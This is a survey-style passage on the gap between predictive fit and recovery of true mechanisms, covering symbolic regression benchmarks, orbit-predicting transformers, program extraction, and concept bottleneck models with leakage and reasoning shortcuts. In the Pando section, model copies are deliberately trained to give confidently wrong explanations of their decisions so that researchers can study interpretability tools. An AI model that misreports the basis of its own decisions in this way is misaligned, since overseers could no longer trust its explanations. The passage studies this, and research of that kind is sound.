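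Estimates of hidden quantities are harder to check because there are no measurements to compare them with. Steinhardt considers a model that estimates how much customers like different drinks from what they buy, without data on the weather. Suppose every customer wants a cold drink on warm days and a hot one on cool days, and half the days are warm. A model with fixed preferences will estimate that everyone likes the two equally. It will predict total sales correctly but be wrong every day about what each customer wants. If the data also show when a café's outdoor tables are open, the model may attribute the demand for cold drinks to the open tables. Its predictions will then be good until the café opens the tables on a cool day. The same problem arises in designing timber auctions, where the seller has to infer how much bidders value the timber in order to predict their bids under new rules.

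Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions across many possible situations, including interventions, not only the one that produced the data. The model would then have to correctly infer any part of a preference that would affect behaviour in one of those situations. But the learner usually has no data from most of them, and Steinhardt doesn't claim to know how to train a model this way. A reader of Steinhardt's post added that even a very stable correlation may not be causal, since siblings' eye colours are correlated everywhere and neither causes the other.

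Some methods partially check their own assumptions. Ni describes one from 2026 that tests every possible causal order of the variables and returns those it doesn't reject. If it rejects them all, the assumed class of models is probably wrong, but the class may still be wrong if some orders pass. For example, when a hidden common cause makes two Gaussian variables correlated, a linear model fits perfectly in both directions, so both orders pass even though neither variable affects the other.

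## Experiments in which the true process is known

The true process behind most datasets is unknown, so researchers can't compare a model with it. In these experiments, they choose the process themselves. They write an equation, simulate a law of physics or train a neural network to follow a known rule, and give a learner only the resulting data. They can then separately measure how well the learner predicts and how much of the process it recovers.

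### Searching for equations

Ordinary regression fits the numbers in an equation whose form is fixed. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. It represents each formula as an expression tree, with operators such as + and sin at the nodes and variables or constants at the leaves. In the tree for *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², for example, the root is a division, one branch multiplies *m*₁ by *m*₂ and the other squares *r*. As with sparse decision trees, symbolic regression programs usually minimise an error plus a penalty for size.

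The number of possible trees grows at least exponentially with the number of operators, so a program can try every formula only up to a small size. Most programs sample formulas instead. Genetic programming starts with a population of formulas, keeps those that fit best, swaps branches between them and repeats. PySR, a leading program, works this way. Because the search favors low error, it can settle near a formula that fits well but has the wrong form.

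*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case in which fit can't identify the right formula. When *x* is large and the data are slightly noisy, *x*² and *x*² + log *x* look the same. At *x* = 100, the logarithm adds 4.6 to 10,000, or less than 0.05%. *ERBench* therefore counts a formula as recovered only if it matches the true one apart from an added constant or a constant factor. For example, 2*x*² counts as a recovery of *x*², but *x*² + log *x* doesn't.

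SRBench, the field's standard benchmark since 2021, has 130 problems with a known equation and 122 without one. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) calculates recovery and fit separately on the 130. Other work reports a "solution rate" that measures fit. In *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (2025), it is the percentage of results with an R² above 0.999, which a wrong formula can achieve if it explains more than 99.9% of the variance. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) nearly doubled the number of methods in SRBench, but according to Kahlmeyer and colleagues, the new version ranks them mainly by predictive accuracy.

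Recovery rates also depend on how strictly researchers compare formulas. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two formulas are equivalent. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) accepted more equivalent forms and reported a rate of 44.7% for SymbolicRegression.jl, the engine behind PySR, compared with an earlier figure of 26.7% on the same problems.

ERBench tests programs on 1,000 secret formulas. Users receive only sampled data, with the variables and rows shuffled, and submit their answers to a website. PySR recovered 29% of the formulas. Another genetic program, gplearn, recovered 5%, and three other programs recovered none. On a public set of physics equations, PySR recovered nearly all of those with up to three operators and almost none of those with more than 13. Each program ran with its default settings, and because the formulas are secret, outsiders can't check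 whether it could express all of them under those settings.

### Equations that language models may remember

Language models add another difficulty, because their training data may include the equations they are supposed to discover. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *LLM-SRBench*, using 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The error fell suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests that the language model was reproducing known formulas rather than improving its guesses from the data.

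They made 239 new problems in two ways. For 111 of them, they took a Feynman equation and solved it for a different variable. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, normally gives the force, but rearranging it gives the distance, *r* = √(*Gm*₁*m*₂/*F*). They dropped any problem that a language model could solve without the data. For the other 128, they combined familiar terms with invented ones. A chemical reaction might have the usual rate −*kA*, where *A* is a concentration, plus an unusual term such as *kA*²/(1 + β*A*⁴). They used a language model to check that each combination was new and a numerical solver to check that it had a solution, and two experts judged whether it was plausible.

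The researchers measured fit by the share of problems in which every test prediction was within 10% of the true value. To measure recovery, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the recovered equation and the true one had the same form once their constants were removed. Its judgments matched those of human judges on 94.6% of 130 sampled problems.

LaSR, which combines PySR with general ideas that a language model extracts from successful formulas, had the best fit on the rearranged equations. With GPT-4o-mini, it fitted 50.5% of them but recovered only 6.3%. LLM-SR, in which the language model writes equations as Python functions and revises them, fitted 39.6% and recovered 31.5%, the highest recovery rate in the study. On the invented materials science problems, LLM-SR fitted 88.3% and recovered 20.2%, while LaSR fitted 72.0% and recovered 28.1%. On both sets of problems, a user choosing between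 the two methods by fit would have picked the one that recovered fewer equations.

These results come from small or old language models, so they don't show what current ones can do, and neither does later work on the benchmark. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 as the judge and found recovery rates below 10% for all the methods it compared. It also found that the judge sometimes altered the constants in the true equation before making the comparison. The main results in *L2G-SR* (October 2026) cover only numerical accuracy, again with small language models.

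Newer benchmarks use altered or invented physical laws. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), NewtonBench has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each based on a known law that its designers altered while keeping the units consistent. The learner chooses its own experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) uses invented force laws and scores agents on more than their predictions, because prediction alone doesn't capture the value of a theory.

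*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested 14 language models and found that how well a model fitted the data did not always match how much of the hidden law it recovered. On measurements of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, GPT-5.5 fitted the data better than the strongest published formula but recovered only the trend in the law. On the bending of light by glass, it recovered the whole law but fitted the data less well than the published formula. Qwen3.7-Max had the best fit on data about gold absorbing neutrons, although its formula contained a second peak that was absent from the data. In a task about how solutions absorb light, all 14 models recovered the textbook part of the law, but none recovered all of it.

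### Planets without Newton

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns this law.

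Researchers used Newton's laws to simulate ten million sequences of planetary positions, then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems outside its training data.

They developed an inductive bias probe to find out what the network had learned. When a learner has only a few examples of a new task, the data don't determine most of its predictions, so those predictions reflect its existing biases. The probe therefore retrains the network on many small artificial datasets and examines how it extrapolates.

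In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers give each board a random label, 0 or 1, retrain the network on a few labelled games and record its predictions for others. They repeat this with new random labels. If the network relies on the board, two games that reach the same board should always get the same prediction, and games that reach different boards should often get different ones. The probe scores each property separately, and a perfect score is 1.

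A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network rely more on the board. Yet the trained network's top predictions were legal moves about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one, so the networks had kept the information needed to predict moves.

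For orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues retrained the orbit network on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of this state. The retrained network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The researchers then tested whether they could recover Newton's force law from the network. They retrained it to predict the strength of the force on each planet and used PySR to find a formula relating its predictions to *m*₁, *m*₂ and *r*. On five samples of solar systems, PySR returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a model that received the true state, PySR returned Newton's law for all five samples. PySR was therefore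 able to find the law, and the fault was in the network's predictions. Since PySR will return some formula for any set of numbers, the five formulas are better evidence that the network lacked Newton's law than that it used five laws of its own.

### Two ways to predict an orbit

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, which started out random, so the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up.

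They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's laws need only two, because over a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²,

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. To see what the network represented, they looked for weighted sums of its internal values that matched known quantities. With two past positions, such sums matched the force almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.999). With 100, they matched the force less well (about 0.9), but matched the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998). Liu and colleagues call these a Newtonian and a Keplerian model.

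The Keplerian model predicted more accurately than the Newtonian one, because 100 positions average out more noise than two. Anyone who chose by accuracy would have rejected the Newtonian model. But neither model is false, since an elliptical orbit follows exactly from Newton's law for a single planet. The models would describe different orbits only if something disturbed the planet, such as a passing star.

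The result is weaker than recovering Newton's law. Liu and colleagues kept the sun's pull constant, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Finding the force among a network's internal values also doesn't show whether the network would use it in a new task, as the earlier probe tested.

### Turning networks into programs

A trained network may contain a simple algorithm that nobody can read. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, which tries to extract the algorithm as Python code. It works with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state *h* from step to step:

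*h*ᵢ = f(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ) and *y*ᵢ = g(*h*ᵢ).

MIPS has four stages:

1. It searches for the smallest network that performs the task with 100% test accuracy.
2. It rewrites the network's weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and tries to give each cluster a label made of bits or whole numbers. The functions f and g then become lookup tables.
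4. It uses symbolic regression to find short formulas for the tables, and puts them into a Python loop.

For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry. The resulting program adds one column at a time, as children learn to do at school. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly.

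MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, meaning that its program was right on every test case. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote code directly from examples, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. The researchers had discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so MIPS failed on 30 networks that made no errors. Some had hidden states too noisy to label correctly. Others, including those that tracked which number was most common, stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS's language of bits and whole numbers can't express.

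A program can solve a task by recovering the correct labels and still have a strange structure. MIPS produced two programs that both correctly sum the last five numbers. One stores five numbers and adds them, much as a person would write it. The other, produced without the second stage, starts with values such as 198 and 483 and updates them with formulas such as *b* − *c* − *d* − *e* + *x* + 480.

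### Networks built to be converted

*Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) avoids the extraction problem by restricting the network from the start. Each internal value of a Transformer Program belongs to a named variable. Its attention heads, which move information between positions, can only copy a value from a position or add up values that match a rule, and its other layers work as lookup tables. The network can blend several options at first, but training gradually narrows them to one. A converter then translates the result directly into Python. Unlike MIPS, which can fail to convert a perfect network, this method always produces a program, though the network may not have learned the task.

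Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, tested the method on nine tasks with known correct answers. They measured the share of complete answers that were right, as well as the share of individual output symbols, which earlier work had used. In a task that ranks symbols by how often they occur, the best program got 82.9% of symbols right but only 16.5% of answers. For addition, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%. Much of the error can arise in the final step, when the network goes from blending options to making fixed choices. In one addition run, the network got 90.5% of answers right before this step, and the program extracted from it got 14.2%.

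Another program had to replace each symbol in a list with the number of times it occurs. It was right on every sampled test, but a search for counterexamples found that it failed on a list of seven 4s. The code showed that the program counted seven correctly but could only answer with numbers from its training data, which went up to six. A second program of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible lists of up to seven items drawn from six symbols. After the researchers added training examples with larger counts, all five retrained networks were right on every list.

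Reading the ranking program explained individual mistakes but did not reveal a general method. In one case, the program correctly counted four 4s but gave this count a weight that made it repeat the 4 where a 3 belonged.

### Decision trees hidden in language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted decision trees in a language model and tested whether interpretability methods could find them. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes-or-no questions such as whether to buy a car. Each case has ten named fields, and each copy follows its own random tree, which uses one to four of the fields. The researchers kept only copies that agreed with their tree on more than 95% of validation cases.

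An agent, GPT-5.1, then sees ten random cases with the copy's answers and, in most conditions, the output of one interpretability tool. It writes a rule in plain English, which a second language model applies to new cases. Accuracy on those cases measures prediction, and a separate F1 score measures how well the rule identifies the fields the tree uses. For example, if a tree uses three fields and the rule names two of them and one wrong field, the F1 is 2/3. Plain English can express the true rule for every tree.

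Two groups of copies also learned to give reasons, one naming the true fields and the other confidently naming wrong ones. A third group had no training in explanation. With truthful copies, simply asking for a reason gave the highest accuracy, 81.8%. With misleading copies, asking lowered accuracy to 73.1%, below the 75.0% the agent reached from the ten cases alone.

For the copies with no training in explanation, the best tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each field contributes to the answer. The table compares it with using the ten cases alone:

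| Fields in the tree | Accuracy, cases alone | Accuracy, with relevance patching | Field F1, cases alone | Field F1, with relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

With four fields, the tool improved the F1 by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6. Knowing the fields isn't enough to predict the answers. A tree of this depth has 15 tests and 16 leaves, and ten cases can reach at most ten of the leaves, so part of the failure is due to a shortage of data. The tool's advantage in accuracy was larger when agents saw only three cases and shrank as they saw more.

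Several well-known tools did not reliably help, including sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal values into features that people can label. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores from most of these tools depended mainly on which field they described, whether or not that field affected the decision. An ordinary search over decision trees that fit the ten cases, with no access to the network, averaged 77.1%, better than every tool except relevance patching and a simpler method of the same family. The search had an advantage because it was limited to trees and the rule was a tree. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the network computes its answers as a tree, so even a tool with a perfect score would have recovered the planted rule but not necessarily the network's own computation.

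### Fit and recovery compared

| Experiment | What counted as recovery | Did the language contain the truth? | Prediction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged equations, LaSR | Same form, ignoring constants | Yes | 50.5% fitted | 6.3% |
| Rearranged equations, LLM-SR | Same form, ignoring constants | Yes | 39.6% fitted | 31.5% |
| Secret formulas, PySR | Same formula, up to a constant shift or factor | Unknown | Not the main score | 29% |
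| Orbits | Newton's law from the predicted forces | Yes, for the formula search | R² above 0.9999 | 0 of 5 samples |
| MIPS | Program right on every test case | Not for continuous quantities | 62 of 62 networks perfect | 32 of 62 programs |
| Transformer Program for counting | Right on every possible list | Not until 7 was a possible answer | 100% of sampled tests | Failed on seven 4s |
| Pando, four fields, relevance patching | Deciding fields named (F1) | Yes | 60.8% accuracy | 56.7% |

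The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For MIPS and the counting program, "recovery" means correct outputs, which is a weaker standard than finding the right equation.

Testing equations on data from outside the range used for fitting can narrow the gap between prediction and recovery. When Shojaee and colleagues did this, the methods that recovered more equations tended to predict better. Kahlmeyer and colleagues show why with a polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes of an object's cooling. It matches those data closely, then predicts that the object will become colder than the room. The test helps only if the candidate equations give clearly different predictions in the new range. For *x*² and *x*² + log *x*, the relative difference shrinks at larger values of *x*, but at *x* = 0.01 the first formula gives 0.0001 and the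 second about −4.6.

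## When the classifier's concepts are not the user's

In the gravitation experiments, everyone knew that *m*₁ and *m*₂ were masses and *r* was a distance. A classifier's terms are often less clear, and they can confuse or mislead the reader in four ways. An input feature may mean nothing to the reader, like the brightness of one pixel. A learned concept may differ from the one it is named for, like the earlier "fever" variable that detects coughing. A name may suggest more than its variable measures, as when "health" stands for the result of one blood test. The model may also rely on a useful concept that people have no word for. All four problems can occur in a classifier with low held-out error.

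### Features without names

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give a table of three objects with two features, X₁ and X₂, and a label, Y:

| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A reader can easily see that Y is 1 exactly when X₁ is 0, and apply this rule to new rows without learning anything about the objects. The rule becomes informative once they know that X₁ means "is the digit one", X₂ means "is red" and Y means "is even".

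A user who has this translation can reach an answer in two ways. They can run the model on the features and translate its output into words, or they can translate the features first and work out the answer from what they mean. Barbiero and colleagues call the model interpretable to that user if both ways always give the same answer.

A translation can work on a few objects and fail on others. If the data contain only zeros and ones, X₁ could equally mean "contains a straight line", and we would need an image of a seven to distinguish the two meanings. Nobody can check every possible image, since even 100 black-and-white pixels allow about 10³⁰ of them. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* proposes checking the translation on a small set of concepts that together contain everything relevant to the label.

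### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from the input and then computes the label from those concepts alone. Versions of the idea date from at least 2009. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to build one from almost any neural network. They give one layer as many units as there are concepts and train each unit to match one concept. The prediction is then

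*ŷ* = f(g(*x*)),

where g turns the input *x* into concept scores and f turns the scores into a label.

They tested the method on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was identifying 200 bird species in photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from its predictions. In joint training, f and g learn together by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error.

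| Training | X-ray grade (root mean square error) | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concept layer, so the last figure comes from linear models that predict the attributes from its internal values. The bottleneck didn't hurt performance on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy somewhat on the birds.

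The main attraction of these models is that a user can intervene on a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can set that concept to "absent" and the model will recompute the grade. This changes only the model's description of the knee. Koh and colleagues point out that correcting a concept such as swelling can improve the prediction even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

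A person can't follow the network that produces the concept scores, so these are not interpretable classifiers in the sense used here. The function f is at least a weighted sum for the birds, but for the x-rays it is itself a small neural network.

The bird attributes also show that an attribute's name can imply more than the variable measures. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced each bird's labels with the most common ones for its species. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, they marked every crow as having black wings. A model that learned these labels perfectly would predict black wings even for a white crow, because its variable would represent whether the bird belongs to a species that usually has black wings.

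### Leakage

A concept score can be accurate and still carry information that its name doesn't cover. Suppose half of a group of patients have a bone spur, half have severe arthritis, and the two are unrelated. A model gives these scores for "bone spur":

| Bone spur | Severe arthritis | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| No | No | 0.1 |

Every score is right when rounded to 0 or 1. But the unrounded scores encode exactly who has severe arthritis, so f can predict the label perfectly from a concept unrelated to it. Researchers call this leakage. Joint training encourages it because g can lower the label error by adjusting its scores this way.

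A common measure, from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), compares what the predicted concept *ĉ* and the true concept *c* reveal about the label *y*. *CBM-Bench* (2026) writes it as

max(0, I(*ĉ*; *y*)/H(*y*) − I(*c*; *y*)/H(*y*)),

where H(*y*) is the entropy of the label and I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable gives about another. In the example, the score provides the whole bit of information about the label and the true concept provides none, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value.

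*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated the effect with artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the label. Models that passed on continuous concept scores still predicted the label with high accuracy. When the researchers rounded the scores first, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should have. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used explanation methods to find which parts of the input affected each concept, and found that those parts did not correspond to anything meaningful. That evidence is weaker, because such explanations can be misleading.

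A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts properly. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and the leakiest of four designs scored 0.108. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002, because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is useful because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If nobody has labelled "scales", for example, a model limited to the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. Leakage allows the model to use the missing information. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model still responds correctly when a user corrects its concepts, and proposes training models to predict the label accurately when every concept has its true value.

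Critics object that a reader can't reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. This reply is not entirely convincing, because if f receives only rounded concepts, a reader can see everything it used. Such a model may predict badly, but a leaky model that predicts well may do so for reasons the reader can't see.

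Closing the leak can make a model's predictions much worse, however. In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a small language model that had to predict each word from 623 named concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an opaque model of similar size, meaning that it typically gave the right word a much lower probability. Adding a channel that bypassed the concepts closed most of the gap.

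### Reasoning shortcuts

Rounding the scores doesn't help if the concept is wrong. A model is most likely to learn wrong concepts when it has labels for the final answer but none for the concepts. It can then predict those labels correctly while giving its concepts unintended meanings, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

Suppose the label is *c*₁ xor *c*₂, so it is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. A model knows this rule and has to learn from images what each bit is. It could learn both bits the wrong way round:

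| True *c*₁, *c*₂ | True label | Model's *c*₁, *c*₂ | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

When each image's label is the xor of two binary concepts, *c*₁ and *c*₂, a classifier that learns both concepts inverted still predicts every label correctly. More labelled images would not correct the concepts, since (1 − *c*₁) xor (1 − *c*₂) always equals *c*₁ xor *c*₂.

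The flip is one of 15 shortcuts in this problem. A network that sees both images can map each of the four true combinations to either of the two combinations with the same label, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to get every label right, only one of which also gets the concepts right. If each image has a separate detector that sees only that image, the flip is the only shortcut. A single image labelled with its true bit would then rule it out.

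*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous case. A self-driving car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Because either one is enough to require stopping, the car can learn a "red light" detector that also responds to pedestrians, and still stop whenever it should. Someone then adds an exception that allows the car to pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. In an emergency, the car mistakes a pedestrian for a red light and drives on. A formal proof that the car always stops for whatever it classifies as a pedestrian would not prevent this accident.

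The problem grows when the model has to learn the rule as well as the concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) works out when labels alone are enough to identify both. It counts a solution as correct if each learned concept is a recoding of one true concept and the learned rule undoes the recoding. By this standard, flipping both bits is an error when the rule and the concept names are fixed, but harmless when the rule is learned too. In that case the concepts have no names yet, and someone who compares them with a few labelled cases will notice that they are reversed.

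For the xor problem, the formula gives 168 combinations of concepts and rules that get every label right. Eight are correct, since we can swap the two concepts and flip each one. The other 160 are shortcuts. In one, the first "concept" is already the answer, the second is always 0, and the rule returns the first.

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended concepts and rule, up to recoding, if four conditions hold:

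1. The input always determines the true concepts.
2. The true concepts always determine the label.
3. The model can't become more confident in a label by spreading its bets over concept combinations that lead to different labels.
4. There are no deterministic shortcuts, meaning shortcuts that map each combination of true concepts to one combination of learned concepts, and each of those to one label.

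The first three conditions ensure that if there are no deterministic shortcuts, there are no probabilistic ones either. To check the fourth, a researcher has to know the true concepts and rule, which is possible in an artificial task but rarely in a real one.

They tested up to six methods on three tasks. The table gives the range of average F1 scores across methods, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | Free of shortcuts? | Labels | Concepts |
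|---|---|---|---|
| Add two handwritten digits | Yes | 0.76–0.98 | 0.80–0.99 |
| Say whether their sum is odd | No | 0.90–0.99 | 0.07–0.49 |
| Classify scenes of two to four objects | No | 0.99 | 0.19–0.25 |

No method recovered the intended concepts on either task with shortcuts. One method was given the true rule in advance, and its concepts still scored only 0.43 and 0.25. Many models merged different digits into one concept, because whether each digit is odd determines whether the sum is odd. Most methods did recover the concepts on the first task, where the labels were sufficient to identify them.

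### How much the labels do

The label on a variable can hide these failures. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth argues that models people call readable are readable largely because of their labels. His example is a causal graph in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The graph seems easy to understand because of its labels, which the mathematics doesn't use. The same graph could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If the labels were random strings, the model would make the same predictions, but a reader would learn very little from it.

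Wentworth concludes that the central problem of interpretability is connecting the parts of a model to things in the world, and that logical and causal models don't solve it any better than neural networks do. Checking that a node labelled "tree" really represents trees is as hard as checking what a neuron represents. The label can also make people think the problem is already solved, a mistake they wouldn't make with a neural network.

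Steven Byrnes accepted the main point but thought the title too strong, because the number of unlabelled parts matters. A model with five is easier to interpret than one with 5,000, though a model with a trillion and one with a quadrillion are both impossible to interpret in practice. He expected probabilistic models with very general abilities to have too many parts to interpret.

Another reader offered a different defense of structured models. The reader argued that discovering a neural network was performing Bayesian inference on a large graph would be major progress, even if researchers couldn't interpret the nodes, and that someone who builds the graph directly has that knowledge from the start. Wentworth partly accepted this argument.

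Wentworth's argument is strongest for variables that a model has learned. In the clinic's flu rule, "temperature" refers to body temperature because a nurse measured it with a thermometer, and anyone can repeat the measurement. No such procedure connects a learned variable to its name. A reader of a small table-based rule therefore has much less to check than a reader of a concept bottleneck model, which supports Byrnes's view that size matters.

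The amount of checking grows quickly. Steerling-8B, a large language model, has about 33,000 named concepts. *The Standard Interpretable Model* found that Steerling-8B's predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of them, which is still too many for a person to inspect. Restricting Steerling-8B to 16 concepts at a time made its predictions worse.

### Concept frustration

Even correctly learned concepts can mislead if an important one is missing. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes positions by their distances from the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But someone who travels down towards the centre gets closer to both. The two distances are accurate, but the traveller can't make sense of how they change without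 a third concept, depth.

The researchers turned this into a test of signs. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, which is positive if they tend to point the same way and negative if they oppose each other. Let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to a third direction that the user has no concept for. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ · S₂).

In the example, the two distances oppose each other, so Z might be −0.5. Both decrease with depth, so S₁ and S₂ might be −0.6 and −0.7. Their product, +0.42, has the opposite sign to Z. The frustration score for a pair of concepts is the size of the largest such product, here 0.42.

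Parisini and colleagues take candidates for the third direction from the features of a sparse autoencoder. They also train an opaque classifier on the same task and measure similarity with most of the weight on directions that change its prediction in uncertain cases. In 50 simulations each of a flat and a round Earth, this weighted similarity was higher for the round Earth (p = 0.005), while ordinary geometric similarity did not differ reliably between the two (p = 0.12).

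A missing concept can reduce accuracy by cancelling part of a known one. Suppose the label depends on the sign of *c* + *u*, where only *c* is known and has a variance of 1. By Parisini and colleagues' formula for Gaussian data, the best classifier based on *c* is right 81% of the time if *u* tends to rise by half a unit when *c* rises by one, and otherwise varies independently with a variance of 1. If *u* tends to fall by half a unit instead, the classifier is right 65% of the time. In 600 simulated datasets, this cancellation reduced the accuracy of concept bottleneck models and distorted their concepts, but an opaque classifier did about as well as when the hidden concepts reinforced the known ones.

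The experiments also included two real tasks. One was to detect sarcasm in news headlines from positive and negative sentiment, with the intensity of sentiment as the missing concept. The other was to distinguish gulls from terns by white upperparts and a gull-like shape, with a solid wing pattern as the missing concept. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced frustration between the other two.

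These results are modest, since both p-values were 0.0488, just under the usual threshold. The researchers also chose groups of concepts that they already knew were frustrated, so the experiments don't show that the score can lead someone to a concept nobody had thought of. A frustrated triple also doesn't always mean that information is missing. If people divide each day between work, sleep and leisure, more of one tends to mean less of each of the others. All three similarities are then negative, which counts as frustration, but anyone who knows the hours of work and sleep can calculate the hours of leisure.

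### Teaching a model the user's concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the answers. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd. They left out every training pair in which an even digit came before an odd one. A model could then learn to subtract one digit's parity from the other's, a rule that works on all the training pairs but not on the missing ones. These are the F1 scores for the predicted labels:

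| What the model received besides the answers | Pairs like those in training | Missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Examples of the rule applied to true digits | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Labels for the digits | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Concept labels helped but were not enough, because a model can recognise digits correctly and still combine them by the wrong rule. Other common remedies, such as training the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts, did not improve the concepts or the rule.

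Labelling every concept is also expensive, so some researchers use vision-language models to do it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that this supervision is only as reliable as the model providing it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* tested three such models on copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong shades of red. The models' answers often differed from each other and from the true order, and two models could change their answers when the same images appeared in the opposite order. For the model that made the most mistakes, the researchers sorted some example images by redness and matched each test image to the nearest example. This recovered the order perfectly without retraining, so the model's internal values contained the information even though its answers did not reflect it. Redness is easy to measure, but for a harder concept someone has to order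 the examples by hand.

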